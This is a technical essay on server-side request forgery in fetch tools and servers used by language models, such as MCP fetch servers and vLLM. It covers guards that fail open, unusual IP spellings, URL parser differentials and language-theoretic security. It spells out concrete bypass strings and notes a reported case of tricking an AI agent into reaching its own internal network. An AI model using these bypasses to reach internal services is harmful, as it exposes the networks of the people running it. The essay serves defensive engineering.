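| Tool | What the guard tested | What it found | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| auth-fetch-mcp | `7f00:1`, the end of a mapped address | Not an IPv4 address | 3.0.2 |
| mcp-fetch | An IPv6 address in brackets | Not an IP address, and no DNS answer | No fix listed by 24 November 2026 |
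| mcp-fetch-server (2025) | The whole URL | Not a private IP address | 1.1.0 |
| n8n-MCP | A mapped address, against rules without IPv6 | No match | 2.47.14 |

Each guard tested a piece of text, and the client later connected to a number that the guard had never computed. Each guard also allowed whatever it could not recognise. In outline, the logic was:

```
1  if text looks like an IP address:
2      return is_forbidden(text)
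3  return "safe"
```

Line 3 is the more serious fault. It permits the request when the check cannot reach an answer, which security engineers call failing open. A function called something like `isPrivate` encourages this because it can only return true or false, so it reports input it cannot interpret as not private. The Node.js functions returned correct results throughout, since `7f00:1` is not an IPv4 address and a bracketed string is not a bare IP address. The guards wrongly treated those results as evidence that the address was not private.

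Browser makers met the same problem in 2001. Microsoft's *Browser Arcana* recounts how a browser at the time treated any host name without dots as a machine on the local intranet and gave it more privileges than a public website. A public website could get those privileges if its IP address was written as a single integer, which has no dots. Microsoft first added special detection for IP addresses. Later, Internet Explorer 7 converted every IP literal to dotted decimal as one of its first steps in reading a URL, so that the checks that followed would all work on the same form.

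These cases cannot show how often such mistakes occur, because they include only tools in which somebody found and reported a flaw. But the developers worked separately and made the same mistake in different ways, which suggests that it is an easy mistake for anyone who starts from the text of an address.

### Comparing numbers instead

The repair is to convert the host to a number before applying any rule. The guard also has to unwrap any IPv4 address embedded in an IPv6 one, and refuse a literal that does not convert:

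```
1   function check_host(host):
2       if host is in square brackets:
3           address = ipv6_number(host without its brackets)
4       else if the last part of host is a number:
5           address = ipv4_number(host)
6       else:
7           return "name"          // look up in DNS, then check each answer
8       if the conversion failed:
9           return "refused"
10      if address embeds an IPv4 address:
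11          address = the embedded IPv4 address
12      if address is in a forbidden range:
13          return "refused"
14      return "allowed"
```

Line 4 uses a rule from the URL Standard to tell addresses from names. If the text after the last dot is a number, in decimal or in hexadecimal with `0x` in front, the host must be an IPv4 address. If the host can't be converted to one, as with `example.255`, the parser rejects it instead of treating it as a name. Without this rule, a guard with a strict IPv4 function could pass `0xA000102` on to a DNS lookup, and the operating system might still convert it to an address.

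In the loopback address from auth-fetch-mcp, `::ffff:7f00:1`, the last two pieces form the number 32,512 × 65,536 + 1 = 2,130,706,433. The loopback range `127.0.0.0/8` runs from 2,130,706,432 (127 × 256³) to 2,147,483,647 (128 × 256³ − 1). The address is inside that range, so line 13 rejects it. The result is the same whether the caller writes the last 32 bits in decimal or hexadecimal, because both produce the same number.

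Working with numbers also fixes two other problems with the naive guard. One comparison of the first 12 bits covers all of `172.16.0.0/12`, and line 7 treats `10.example.com` as a name because its last part is not a number.

Developers should leave the conversion to a maintained library. The patch for auth-fetch-mcp uses a hand-written pattern that recognises two groups of hexadecimal digits. This fixes the reported flaw, but a hand-written pattern covers only the forms its author knew about. Node.js has a `BlockList` class that compares addresses numerically and also matches an IPv4 rule against the mapped form. Python's `ipaddress` module can extract the IPv4 address from a mapped one. A library can have bugs too, but its maintainers can correct them once for every program that uses it.

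The library should also accept the same address formats as the guard's policy. A loose converter accepts all five spellings in the first table and produces the right number, while a strict one rejects four of them. Either is safe as long as line 9 rejects any address that fails to convert. With a strict converter, fewer later programs can misread the result, and users lose very little because they hardly ever give an assistant a web address in octal.

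Some tools can refuse every IP literal, which is one of the workarounds OSV gives for n8n-MCP. Microsoft's example of a reasonable use for IP literals is reaching network devices such as switches and routers, which a public fetch tool should not contact anyway. The test for a literal must cover every spelling, because a rule that looks only for brackets or four decimal numbers will miss `167772418` unless the parser has already converted it.

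### What numeric comparison leaves open

The mapped form is not the only way to embed an IPv4 address in an IPv6 address. NAT64, a translation system that lets IPv6-only machines reach IPv4 services, does it too. ClawBeat's *How I Tricked OpenClaw Into Attacking Its Own Network* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post by Anurag Mewar, reports that a request from the agent OpenClaw reached an internal destination through a NAT64 address. The summary is poor evidence for the details of that case, but the general problem follows from how NAT64 works. Line 10 handles only the embeddings it was written to recognize. Line 12 likewise depends on a list of forbidden ranges, so even a numeric check is still a blocklist unless it accepts only globally reachable addresses.

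The check also depends on the guard and the client extracting the same host from the URL. Thaler stresses that a canonical form helps only if every program uses the same one, and studies have found that URL parsers often parse the same URL differently. If the guard and the client extract different hosts, the guard can check its host correctly and still let the client connect to a forbidden address.

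Most URLs contain a name instead of a numeric address, and for those `check_host` returns at line 7 without checking anything. The guard still has to look up the name, apply the numeric test to every address returned, and refuse the request if there are none. Even then, the client may look up the name again a moment later and get a different address. Redirects cause a similar problem, because a harmless first URL can lead to a forbidden address. For auth-fetch-mcp, Positive Technologies recommends running the guard again on every page the browser navigates to, including redirect targets.

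## When the checker and the client read one URL differently

Before `check_host` can test a host, other code must extract it from the URL. The HTTP client then extracts the host again before it connects. If the two split the URL in different places, `check_host` approves one host and the client contacts another. Security researchers call this disagreement a parser differential.

An allowlist rejects unfamiliar spellings of a host, but it does not prevent a parser differential. The checker finds a permitted host in the URL and lets the request through, but the client parses the same URL differently and connects to another host.

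### Two standards for one string

Two organisations publish rules for URLs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published RFC 3986, a URL grammar, in 2005. WHATWG first published the URL Standard in 2012 and still changes it. Kallus and Smith (2023), in *dippy_gram*, identify error handling as the main difference. RFC 3986 defines which strings are valid and leaves each developer to decide what to do with the rest, while the URL Standard also defines what a parser should do with malformed input.

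The two also disagree on details. Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, compares them part by part in daniel.haxx.se's *URL Interop*. He warns that his comparison may be out of date, but these differences still hold:

| | RFC 3986 | URL Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Slashes after `https:` | Exactly two | Any number, even none |
| Backslash | Not a slash, and not a valid character | Counts as a slash in web addresses |
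| Space in the path | Not allowed | Becomes `%20` |
| Port number | Any number of digits | No higher than 65535 |

Programming languages have been slower than browsers to adopt the URL Standard. *Parsing Millions of URLs per Second* (2023) found that the standard libraries of Java, Go, PHP and Python did not support it. PHP 8.5 added parsers for RFC 3986 and the URL Standard in November 2025, but existing code still calls the older `parse_url` function. Writing a new parser is also a lot of work, since the one in that paper runs to about 20,000 lines.

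Many libraries follow neither standard exactly. Kallus and Smith found that some aim for partial compatibility with both, or with RFCs that RFC 3986 replaced. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of parsers for another format, describes the same mixture three years later. A developer therefore can't predict how a library will split an odd URL just from the standard named in its documentation.

### A fix that matched only one of two clients

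vLLM runs language models on a server. When a prompt includes the URL of an image, recording or video, vLLM downloads the file. An advisory in October 2025 reported an SSRF vulnerability in this feature. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2011* (2026), the maintainers addressed it by adding an option that limits downloads to an allowlist of domains.

The allowlist check parsed the URL with `urlparse`, from Python's standard library, while the client that made the request used urllib3. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) explains that the two treat backslashes differently, which let an attacker get past the allowlist. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-24779.

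The repaired check used urllib3's parser, so it now matched the client. But vLLM also had an asynchronous download function that used a different client, aiohttp, which splits URLs with a third library, yarl. In March 2026 the maintainers disclosed that the new check failed there too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) shows how urllib3 and yarl read a URL like `https://allowed.example\@other.example/` (the hostnames here are placeholders).

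| Parser | Used by | Host it finds | What it does with the backslash |
|---|---|---|---|
| urllib3 | The check | `allowed.example` | Encodes it as `%5C` and puts it in the path, with everything after it |
| yarl | The client | `other.example` | Treats everything before the `@` as a user name |

The check finds `allowed.example` on its list and approves the URL. The client then connects to `other.example`, which could be a machine on the internal network. This second flaw, CVE-2026-25960, affected versions 0.15.1 and 0.16.0, and version 0.17.0 fixed it.

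OSV attributes the January mismatch to the two parsers following different standards, but this is doubtful because *yoU aRe a Liar* (Ajmani, Koishybayev and Kapravelos) classifies both as RFC 3986 parsers. Neither standard allows a backslash in a user name, so the URL was malformed under both. Both libraries accepted it anyway and interpreted it differently.

Kallus and Smith had published this parsing discrepancy in May 2023, with yarl and urllib3 interpreting the URL differently, and described it as already well known. The maintainers' fix was sound for the client it was designed around, but they apparently missed that a second function in the same file used a different client.

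### What the comparison studies measured

Three research teams compared URL parsers in 2022. Reynolds, Bates and Bailey (2022), in *Equivocal URLs*, tested fifteen and found that every one departed from the standards somewhere. They reduced thousands of differences to seven pitfalls for developers. Some differences would lead two clients given the same URL to contact different hosts. The researchers also used such differences to get malicious URLs past Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, two services that classify URLs as safe or dangerous. Those services have the same problem as a gateway because they judge a URL that a different program will open.

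The security companies Claroty and Snyk examined 16 libraries by hand. Claroty's *Exploiting URL Parsing Confusion* sorts the inconsistencies into five classes:

- missing or malformed schemes
- irregular numbers of slashes
- backslashes
- URL-encoded characters
- URLs that need a parser specific to their scheme

The team also reported eight vulnerabilities in web applications and libraries. At least five were open redirects, in which a trusted site sends a visitor's browser to an address the attacker chose. These flaws show that parser differences cause real security bugs, but they give little indication of how often those bugs are SSRFs. Developers have since patched all eight, except in unsupported versions of Flask software.

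Ajmani and colleagues automated the comparison by running 1,445 URLs from parsers' test suites through other parsers. They tested eight parsers in total: six libraries, curl and Chrome's parser. They counted 4,262 inconsistencies, of which 56% affected the scheme, host or port, which determine where a request goes.

That total is a poor guide to how often parsers disagree about ordinary links, because developers deliberately fill test suites with awkward input and one URL can count several times if several parsers disagree about it. Parsers differed in about three-quarters of comparisons on the 497 URLs from the test suite of one library, whatwg-url. The total also includes cases in which one parser refused the URL. Those are usually harmless for SSRF, because a refusal by either the guard or the client stops the request. The danger arises when both accept the URL but find different hosts,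 and an attacker needs only one such URL, even if they are rare in normal traffic.

These counts describe software that is four years old, and developers have fixed some of the bugs. Kallus and Smith tested six Python parsers in 2023. They took 200 URLs from a browser engine's test suite and changed them automatically to look for disagreements between the parsers. By the time they published, their reports had led to two patches in Python's standard library and one each in urllib3 and the library rfc3986. But a patch to one library does not determine how the others should behave, and it can create a new disagreement with a library that still behaves the old way. The vLLM flaws, which came four years after the first studies, are better evidence about current software than the old totals.

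### Where the disagreements come from

*A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, traces 18 known cases of parsers reading the same input differently, in many formats, to their causes. Some were plain programming errors. In one Android case, the program that verified an app read a length as a signed number, while the program that unpacked it read the same bytes as unsigned. The verifier therefore read a large enough value as negative and checked different bytes from the ones Android installed.

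Other cases began with two parsers ending a field at different places. In the vLLM flaw, one parser ended the host at the backslash and the other read it from after the `@`. Parsers can also reduce the same input to different canonical forms. For example, a proxy might normalize a path before checking it, while the server behind it applies different normalization rules and gets a different path.

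Nested formats add more chances for error. A mistake in decoding characters can change how a program reads the structure that contains them. A tool call has several layers, because the URL is a string inside a JSON message and may itself contain encoded characters. Two programs can also split a message into the same parts and still act differently if one obeys a field that the other ignores.

The checker and the client can read a URL differently because the specification is ambiguous or because developers have to reconcile several specifications. URLs have had two competing ones since 2012. Ali and Smith also count people as parsers. Someone asked to approve a tool call containing the vLLM URL would probably read `allowed.example` as its destination, which is how the faulty check parsed it.

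Ali and Smith first assumed a simple model in which two parsers accept the same valid input but build different structures from it. Their cases did not fit this model because the input was often invalid and both parsers should have rejected it. Reynolds and colleagues likewise concluded that URL libraries had favoured permissiveness over following the standards strictly.

By refusing malformed URLs, a gateway's developer can avoid many disagreements between parsers without deciding which standard is right. Sonar, a company that makes code-analysis tools, found that the Go and Ruby parsers it tested returned an error for the backslash URL, and concluded that rejecting ambiguous input is safer than guessing. Parsers may still disagree about the URLs that a strict gateway accepts. Proving that two parsers agree on every input is a much harder problem, and LangSec researchers have studied which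 kinds of grammar make it possible.

### Parsing with the code that connects

In *Don't mix URL parsers* (daniel.haxx.se), Stenberg advises using "one and only one" parser. After a 2017 conference talk on exploiting parser differences, the curl project gave applications access to the URL parser inside libcurl, the library that makes curl's transfers. An application that already fetches pages with libcurl can now check a URL with the same code that will fetch it. It can also pass the parsed URL to libcurl, so nothing has to parse the original string again.

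To prevent SSRF, it matters more that the guard and client parse a URL the same way than that they parse it correctly. If a bug in a shared parser picks out the wrong host, the user may get an error or an unexpected page, but the client still contacts the host that the guard checked.

Sharing one parser prevents this kind of failure if the guard and the client run in the same program and every function that sends requests uses that parser with the same settings. Using one programming language is not enough, since a single Python feature in vLLM used three URL parsers. Redirect targets have to go through the same parser too. TechRepublic's *URL parsing* reports that Claroty and Snyk advise developers to start by identifying which parsers their software uses. In the inventory of inputs, that means recording in each row both the library that checks the URL and the library that connects.

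A shared parser also doesn't stop the guard from misclassifying the host it receives. In the bracketed-address case, the guard received the right host but failed to recognise it as an IP address.

Sometimes the client has its own parser and offers no way to replace it. The guard can then build a new URL from the parts it checked and discard the original:

```
1  parts = parse(url)
2  if parsing failed or parts.host is not permitted:
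3      return "refused"
4  clean = rebuild(parts.scheme, parts.host, parts.port, parts.path, parts.query)
5  return http_get(clean)          // never the original string
```

Similarly, the code in OSV's *GHSA-pf3h-qjgv-vcpr* (2026) shows that by April 2026, vLLM's synchronous download function gave the client the URL that urllib3 wrote out after parsing, instead of the text the user sent. For the example above, that URL is `https://allowed.example/%5C@other.example/`. The host now ends at an ordinary slash and the `@` is in the path, so both yarl and urllib3 would read the host as `allowed.example`.

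The same advisory shows the limits of fixing one function at a time. Another part of vLLM, which processes batches of audio files, downloaded URLs without checking the host. Version 0.19.0 fixed that flaw.

Rebuilding works only if no checked part contains a character that another parser could treat as a boundary. The parser may not ensure this. All six libraries in Kallus and Smith's study accepted a host containing a vertical bar, which both standards forbid. The guard should test each part before line 4, for instance by allowing only letters, digits, hyphens and dots in a host name and by converting the port to a number within range. It should also leave out user information, as line 4 does, unless the tool needs it.

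### When the gateway and the tool server share no code

A gateway often can't share a parser with the tool server because they are separate programs, perhaps written in Go and Python by different organisations. Even if both could call libcurl, the gateway's owner can't make someone else's tool server use it. Sonar warns that the risk is higher in systems like this, where one language's parser sits in front of another's.

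Stenberg suggests parsing the URL once in such cases and passing the separated parts between programs. If one team controls both the gateway and the tool, it can replace the tool's single `url` argument with separate fields for the scheme, host, port and path. But most HTTP clients require a complete URL, so the tool server has to join the parts again, and its client will parse the result. The restrictions on each part are therefore as necessary as when the guard rebuilds the URL.

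A third-party fetch tool will usually accept only a complete URL, but the gateway can still replace the model's text with a rebuilt URL before forwarding the call. *WAFFLED* (2025) tested a similar defence for web application firewalls, which inspect requests before a website receives them. Its HTTP-Normalizer rewrites each request to follow the standards before passing it to an application with a different parser. The paper reports that this could in theory prevent every bypass it found, without much loss of usability. The result is for whole HTTP requests, so it supports the approach but doesn't prove that any particular URL rewriter is safe.

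Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, found that neither comparing two parsers' results nor checking a tool call and forwarding its original bytes stopped attackers who knew the defence. Parsing the call once and passing on the parsed version stopped every attack the researchers built. A gateway that approves a URL and then forwards the original string is using the second of the failed defences.

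Rewriting a URL can break some legitimate links, such as download links with a signature calculated from the exact path and query, because changing how a character is encoded can make the signature invalid. A gateway can instead compare the rebuilt URL with the original and, if they differ, refuse the call with an error message that the URL must be written plainly.

The gateway's owner may still not know which parser a remote tool server uses, or when an update will change it. The gateway and the server are unlikely to read a plain URL differently, but the host actually chosen can be seen only in the program that opens the connection.

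## The LangSec argument for recognizing the whole input first

The guards in auth-fetch-mcp, mcp-fetch and vLLM each checked part of a URL and then let another program act on it. None of them first checked that the whole string was input the tool's author meant to accept. Language-theoretic security (LangSec) is a line of research that treats this practice as a main cause of insecure input handling in all kinds of software. Its founding papers date from about 2011 and draw on formal language theory, the study of sets of strings and the machines that determine whether a string belongs to a given set.

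### Languages, grammars and recognizers

A formal language is a set of strings. It can be finite, like the two URLs that MITRE's corrected sample code accepts, or infinite, like the set of all balanced brackets. A grammar is a finite list of rules that generates exactly the strings in a language. Two rules are enough for balanced brackets:

```
S → [ S ] S
S → (nothing)
```

Starting from `S` and applying rules until no `S` remains can produce `[]`, `[][]` or `[[]]`, but never `][`.

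A recognizer is code that decides whether a string belongs to a language. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, name three properties it should have. If L is the language and A is the set of strings the recognizer accepts, they are:

- **Soundness:** A ⊆ L, so the recognizer accepts nothing outside the language.
- **Completeness:** L ⊆ A, so it accepts everything in the language.
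- **Termination:** it reaches an answer for every string, valid or not.

Textbooks often use "recognizer" for a machine that may run forever on an invalid string, and "decider" for one that always stops. A security check has to be a decider, since otherwise an attacker could disable the service with one input that makes the check run forever.

The naive guard is a poor recognizer for the language of URLs that are safe to fetch. It is unsound because it accepts the private address `0xA000102` if its parser leaves the host as typed. It is also incomplete because it refuses the harmless site `10.example.com`.

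### The Chomsky classes

In 1959, Noam Chomsky classified grammars by how much they can express. Each class matches a type of machine, which can recognize languages in its own class and in weaker classes, but not every language in a stronger one. Each example below belongs to its own class and to none of the classes above it.

| Class | Machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state machine, which has a fixed amount of memory | One or more digits, such as `8443` |
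| Deterministic context-free | Machine with one stack that never has to guess its next step | Balanced brackets, such as `[[][]]` |
| Context-free | Machine with one stack that may guess | Even-length palindromes, such as `abba` |
| Context-sensitive | Machine whose memory grows in proportion to the input | Equal runs of three letters, such as `aabbcc` |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine, which has unlimited memory | Computer programs that eventually stop |

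A finite-state machine cannot check that brackets match because they may nest more deeply than its memory allows. A stack solves this by storing each opening bracket and removing it when its closing bracket arrives. One stack is not enough to check that strings like `aabbcc` have equal numbers of each letter, because matching the `b`s against the `a`s empties the stack and leaves nothing to count the `c`s against.

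In the last class, a recognizer can run a program and accept it once it stops. While the program is still running, no algorithm can tell in every case whether it will ever stop, so computer scientists call the problem undecidable.

An agent's tool call involves more than one class of formal language. JSON lets values nest to any depth, so a JSON parser needs a stack, but a finite-state machine is enough to recognize a port number inside the message.

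### Why every input handler is a recognizer

LangSec's argument starts from two premises. The first is that a program's valid inputs form a language, even if nobody has written down its grammar. The second is that the code handling those inputs is a recognizer, whether or not its author thinks of it as one, because any program acts on some strings and refuses others. LangSec's *Language-theoretic Security*, a short statement of the approach, warns that in ad hoc code the real recognizer ends up scattered through the program and doesn't match what the programmers assumed about their data.

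A program can be exploited when its checks let through strings outside the language its later code was written to handle, even if that code is correct for every string in the language. An attacker can look for one of those extra strings and use it to put the program in a state nobody planned for. Sassaman and colleagues call these states and the steps between them a "weird machine", and regard the attacker's input as a program that runs on it.

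Sergey Bratus, a co-author of that paper, contrasts writing parsers with other engineering in Farrow's *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (2020). A bridge has to withstand winds up to a known speed, while a parser has to behave predictably on any input. Few programmers can predict how a parser will behave on every input unless they restrict what it accepts.

*What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* by Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021) describes a blocklist version of this mistake. A communications module made by Thales checked whether a requested file path was forbidden, but the check only recognized paths written with a single slash. If an attacker wrote two, the check found no match, and the code that followed ignored the extra slash and used the forbidden path. The module checked for bad requests without first checking that the request was well formed. The guards that missed unusual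 spellings of IP addresses had the same flaw.

LangSec's terms also make the difference between blocklists and allowlists precise. Let d(s) be the address an HTTP client would connect to when given the string s, and let F be the set of forbidden addresses. The dangerous strings are then

D = { s : d(s) ∈ F }.

To be safe, a blocklist has to be a complete recognizer of dangerous strings, including malformed ones that no standard permits but the client accepts. Its author therefore has to know everything the client might do. An allowlist only has to be a sound recognizer of safe strings, meaning that it accepts no dangerous ones, and its author can examine every form it accepts.

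### Minimal power and matching parsers

Sassaman and colleagues draw two design principles from this argument. The first is to grant an input only as much computational power as it needs. A format's designer should choose the weakest class of language that meets the format's needs, and the parser should be no more powerful than that language requires. They regard computing power as a privilege, like permission to read a file, because an attacker who finds a flaw in the parser may be able to use all the power the parser has.

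A recognizer can also be too weak. Several tools for stopping SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query, modelled acceptable queries with finite-state machines. The developers of one tool argued that this simplification did no harm in practice because they had found no code that built nested structures. Sassaman and colleagues found four rules in the PostgreSQL database's grammar that produce nested structures.

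The second principle is that components exchanging messages need equivalent parsers. Some certificate authorities and browsers parsed the names in security certificates differently. An attacker could ask an authority to sign a certificate for `www.paypal.com` followed by a null character and a domain the attacker owned. The authority read the whole name, saw that it ended in the attacker's domain and signed the certificate. Some browsers stopped reading at the null character and accepted the certificate as PayPal's. As in vLLM, a check approved one name and another program used a different one. Sassaman and colleagues similarly object to add-on monitors because a monitor has to interpret every input exactly as the system it protects does.

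Whether anyone can verify that two parsers accept the same language depends on the class of grammar they implement. This equivalence problem is undecidable for context-free grammars in general, but Géraud Sénizergues proved that it is decidable for deterministic ones. LangSec researchers therefore advise designers to stay within the deterministic context-free class. Even there, it is undecidable whether one language contains another. This is a drawback for a gateway because its developer may only want to know that the tool server can handle everything the gateway lets through.

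The 2011 report makes a mistake on this point. It states that all unambiguous context-free grammars are deterministic. A grammar is ambiguous if it can give one string two different structures. The following grammar for even-length palindromes is unambiguous, because the outermost letters always determine which rule comes first:

```
S → a S a
S → b S b
S → (nothing)
```

But no deterministic stack machine can recognize this language, because it would have to store letters until the middle of the string and then start comparing, and nothing marks the middle. After reading `abba`, the machine may have reached the end of the string or only the middle of `abbaabba`.

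Some unambiguous grammars generate languages that are not deterministic, so a designer who relied on the report's statement could wrongly conclude that Sénizergues's result applied to a grammar because it was unambiguous. The main argument still holds, because LangSec's advice depends on a grammar being deterministic, and every deterministic context-free language has an unambiguous grammar.

### Shotgun parsing and the other errors

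*The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) turns these principles into a list of seven errors that a code reviewer can look for. The best known is shotgun parsing, in which a programmer scatters checks through the code that processes the input and hopes one of them will catch each bad case. When a late check fails, the program has already acted on part of the input.

The naive guard is a small example. It parses the URL on line 5, tests the host on line 6 and then passes the original string to an HTTP client, which parses it again. If the site redirects, the client parses another URL, which the guard has not checked.

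| Error | Example from Momot and colleagues | Part in the URL failures |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing | The web framework Rails failed to filter dots from a file path, leaving the operating system to decide which paths were valid | Yes. The client parses the URL again after the check |
| Input-handling code with more power than it needs | The search engine Elasticsearch accepted scripts in a general-purpose language and tried to remove the dangerous parts | No clear case |
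| Input language beyond deterministic context-free | An image format let commands move the position at which Adobe Reader wrote data, and the program did not check the limits | No |
| Differing interpretations | Android's signature checker and its installer read the same package differently | Yes. vLLM's check and client found different hosts |
| Incomplete specification | An old encryption protocol explained how to handle unencrypted key bits, but said little about when to allow them | Partly. RFC 3986 leaves malformed URLs to each developer |
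| Overloaded field | A time protocol used its key-number field to signal that no authentication was needed | Partly. A URL's host can be a name or an address |
| Permissive processing of invalid input | In the Heartbleed flaw, OpenSSL processed messages that were shorter than they claimed to be | Yes. vLLM's libraries accepted a URL that both standards forbid |

Permissive processing also covers the guards that failed open, such as the one that gave `is_ip_private` a whole URL.

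Momot and colleagues consider it harmless for a field to have two uses if a separate marker shows which one applies. In a URL's host field, square brackets mark an IPv6 address, but an IPv4 address has no marker, so a program has to work out from the text itself whether `167772418` is a name or an address.

To estimate how much these errors matter, Momot and colleagues read the reports of all 47 CVE-numbered vulnerabilities in the encryption library OpenSSL from January 2015 to June 2016. They judged that avoiding the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them, or 74.5%. They attributed 13 of the 35 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. The other 12 of the 47 mostly involved cryptography or the timing of parallel operations.

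That share is high for a library whose main job is cryptography, but LangSec's advocates estimated it by judging what would have happened in one program under a different design. A fairer test would compare similar projects that did and did not follow LangSec, but few projects have followed it. Ali and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, developers had not adopted the approach much and no one had studied whether programmers find its tools usable.

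### Undecidability does not explain SSRF

Neither the 47 OpenSSL flaws nor the URL failures came from an input language beyond the deterministic context-free class. Sassaman and colleagues, however, base their argument mainly on undecidability. They suggest that some formats keep producing vulnerabilities because their designers unwittingly set programmers an unsolvable problem.

Recognizing a URL's host is an easy problem to solve. The rules in RFC 3986 are not recursive, so a programmer could expand the entire URL grammar, including the host, into one long regular expression. An allowlist of host names is simpler still, because every finite set of strings is a regular language.

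Equivalence is also decidable for regular languages. A program can simulate two finite-state machines reading the same input and track the pair of states they are in. A machine with 40 states and another with 60 can be in at most 2,400 pairs, so the program can check every pair they can reach. If it finds a pair in which only one machine accepts, the input that led there is a string that one machine accepts and the other rejects. If it finds no such pair, the machines accept the same language.

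This test would still have missed the vLLM flaw, because both libraries accepted the malicious URL. LangSec's equivalence results concern which strings a parser accepts, but a guard also depends on what the parser extracts. For simple parsers, the test can cover extraction too if each machine recognizes URLs with a mark on either side of the host. Two parsers then agree only if they put the marks in the same places. If finding the host takes a fixed amount of memory, these marked URLs also form a regular language, so the same comparison works.

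Real URL libraries, however, are programs in general-purpose languages, and nobody has a finite-state machine for urllib3 or yarl. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can answer any non-trivial question about behaviour correctly for every program, including whether two programs always give the same result. Undecidability is therefore an obstacle to a universal tool for comparing URL parsers.

But Rice's theorem applies equally to programs that add two numbers, yet addition can be implemented safely. The difficulty comes from how programmers wrote the parsers, not from URLs. Two teams could avoid it by sharing a parser or generating their parsers from one grammar. In vLLM, separate teams wrote two recognizers without coordinating, and a third team combined them. That lack of coordination explains the failure much better than any limit on computation.

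For regular languages, allowlists and blocklists are equally powerful in theory. The complement of a regular language, meaning all the strings outside it, is also regular, so anyone who can write an exact allowlist for a regular language could also write an exact blocklist of everything else. Developers' blocklists fail because nobody has listed all the strings that a particular client will turn into a forbidden address.

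LangSec's second principle is therefore far more useful than its first for URL arguments. The first matters more for tools that accept scripts or database queries, where the argument can be a program.

### How liberal a receiver should be

Many parsers accept malformed URLs because their developers followed Postel's law, also called the robustness principle. In the TCP specification, Jon Postel advised programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". The advice helped the early internet grow, because programs written by different people could communicate despite small mistakes on either side.

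Sassaman and colleagues argue that this benefit reduces security. Two liberal parsers may repair the same malformed message in different ways, whereas strict parsers would both refuse it. Momot and colleagues advise programmers to be "definite" about what they accept. If a program has to support a faulty client, they prefer adding that client's messages to the specification over handling them as silent exceptions.

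Repairing input can also create the pattern the repair was meant to remove. The lecture notes *Secure Input Handling* (Poll, 2024) describe a program that deleted double dots and double slashes from file paths to keep users inside one folder. In some paths, the deletions joined the remaining characters into a new double dot.

Opinion among internet standards writers has also shifted. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), published by the Internet Architecture Board as RFC 9413, discusses the hazards of applying Postel's principle too broadly. It is milder than the draft it replaced, whose file name included the words "postel-was-wrong", and it acknowledges that some interpretations of the principle help keep the internet healthy. As an alternative, it recommends active maintenance, in which engineers keep updating specifications and software so that ambiguity decreases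 over time. The RFC is informational, so it sets no requirements.

The URL Standard accepts odd slashes and octal addresses, but it specifies the result for each of them. Accepting malformed URLs would cause few disagreements if every program followed the standard, but many programs don't follow it.

The best argument for accepting malformed input is that refusing it can hurt someone who cannot fix it. A browser that rejected every malformed link would frustrate its users, and the author of the page might have stopped maintaining it years ago. This argument is much weaker for a fetch tool, because the sender is usually a language model that can read an error message and correct the URL. Some links that work in a browser will still fail, but a refusal does little harm compared with a request to the metadata service.

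### Poll's objection

Erik Poll, a computer scientist at Radboud University, accepts LangSec's account of why parsers fail but argues that LangSec has concentrated on only half the problem. His paper *LangSec revisited* (2018) divides input flaws into processing flaws and forwarding flaws. A processing flaw is a bug in the code that handles the input, such as a PDF viewer that writes past the end of its memory when it opens a malformed file. The attacker exploits behaviour that the programmer did not intend.

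A forwarding flaw arises when a program passes input to another system and accidentally exposes one of that system's intended features. The second system parses the input correctly and works as designed. In SQL injection, for example, the database correctly runs a valid query that the website's owner never meant to let a visitor write.

According to Poll, nearly all the work presented at the annual LangSec workshop concerned processing flaws. The usual remedies for these flaws are clear specifications, simple input languages, automatically generated parsers and a strict separation between parsing and processing. A team could apply them all, remove every parser bug and still have SQL injection vulnerabilities. Poll also doubts that the advice against shotgun parsing can fully apply, since a database has to parse queries after the website has parsed its input.

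Forwarding also makes it harder to assign responsibility. The website's output language is the database's input language, so either side could prevent the attack, and the developers of each may assume that the other side will. According to Poll, both types of flaw arise partly because programs handle too many languages and many of those languages are too expressive.

Basic SSRF is a forwarding flaw. The string `http://169.254.169.254/` is a valid URL, so a sound and complete URL recognizer would accept it. The HTTP client parses it correctly, and the metadata service responds as designed. Better URL parsers would not have helped any of the five organisations that fixed the flaws Mohiuddin reported, because those flaws were all of this kind.

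The bypasses in mcp-fetch and vLLM are processing flaws in checks that developers had added to stop a forwarding flaw. SSRF therefore involves both kinds of flaw that Poll distinguishes, and a developer who fixes only the parsing will have a correct parser that still accepts internal addresses.

Ali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. One of the ten cases they studied was a photograph that made some Android phones restart endlessly when set as wallpaper. Converting the image's colours produced a number too large for the code that followed. The file was valid, so checking it against the official image grammar would not have prevented the restarts. Ali and colleagues recommend narrowing such a grammar to cover only what the program can handle safely, or fixing the program to handle everything the grammar allows.

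### Recognizing what the tool may send

The same idea provides a reply to Poll. The language to recognize is the set of URLs that this tool should fetch, which is much smaller than the set of all valid URLs. The 2011 report by Sassaman and colleagues had already treated injection this way, describing an SQL injection as a query that is valid for the database on its own but invalid for the database's role in the larger application.

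They illustrate this with Dejector, a tool that Patterson and Robert Hansen presented in 2005. Dejector starts with a set of queries the application is known to need. It then removes from the SQL grammar every rule that those queries don't use and generates a recognizer from what remains. An injected command changes the structure of the query, so the recognizer rejects it even though the database would have run it. Dejector uses PostgreSQL's own grammar, which avoids a mismatch with the database but ties the tool to one version of PostgreSQL's parser.

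In 2020, Bratus told Farrow that a program's outputs, and the code that writes them, matter as much as its inputs. Much of the disagreement with Poll is therefore about emphasis. LangSec had an answer to forwarding flaws from the start, but Poll was right that its followers worked mostly on parsers.

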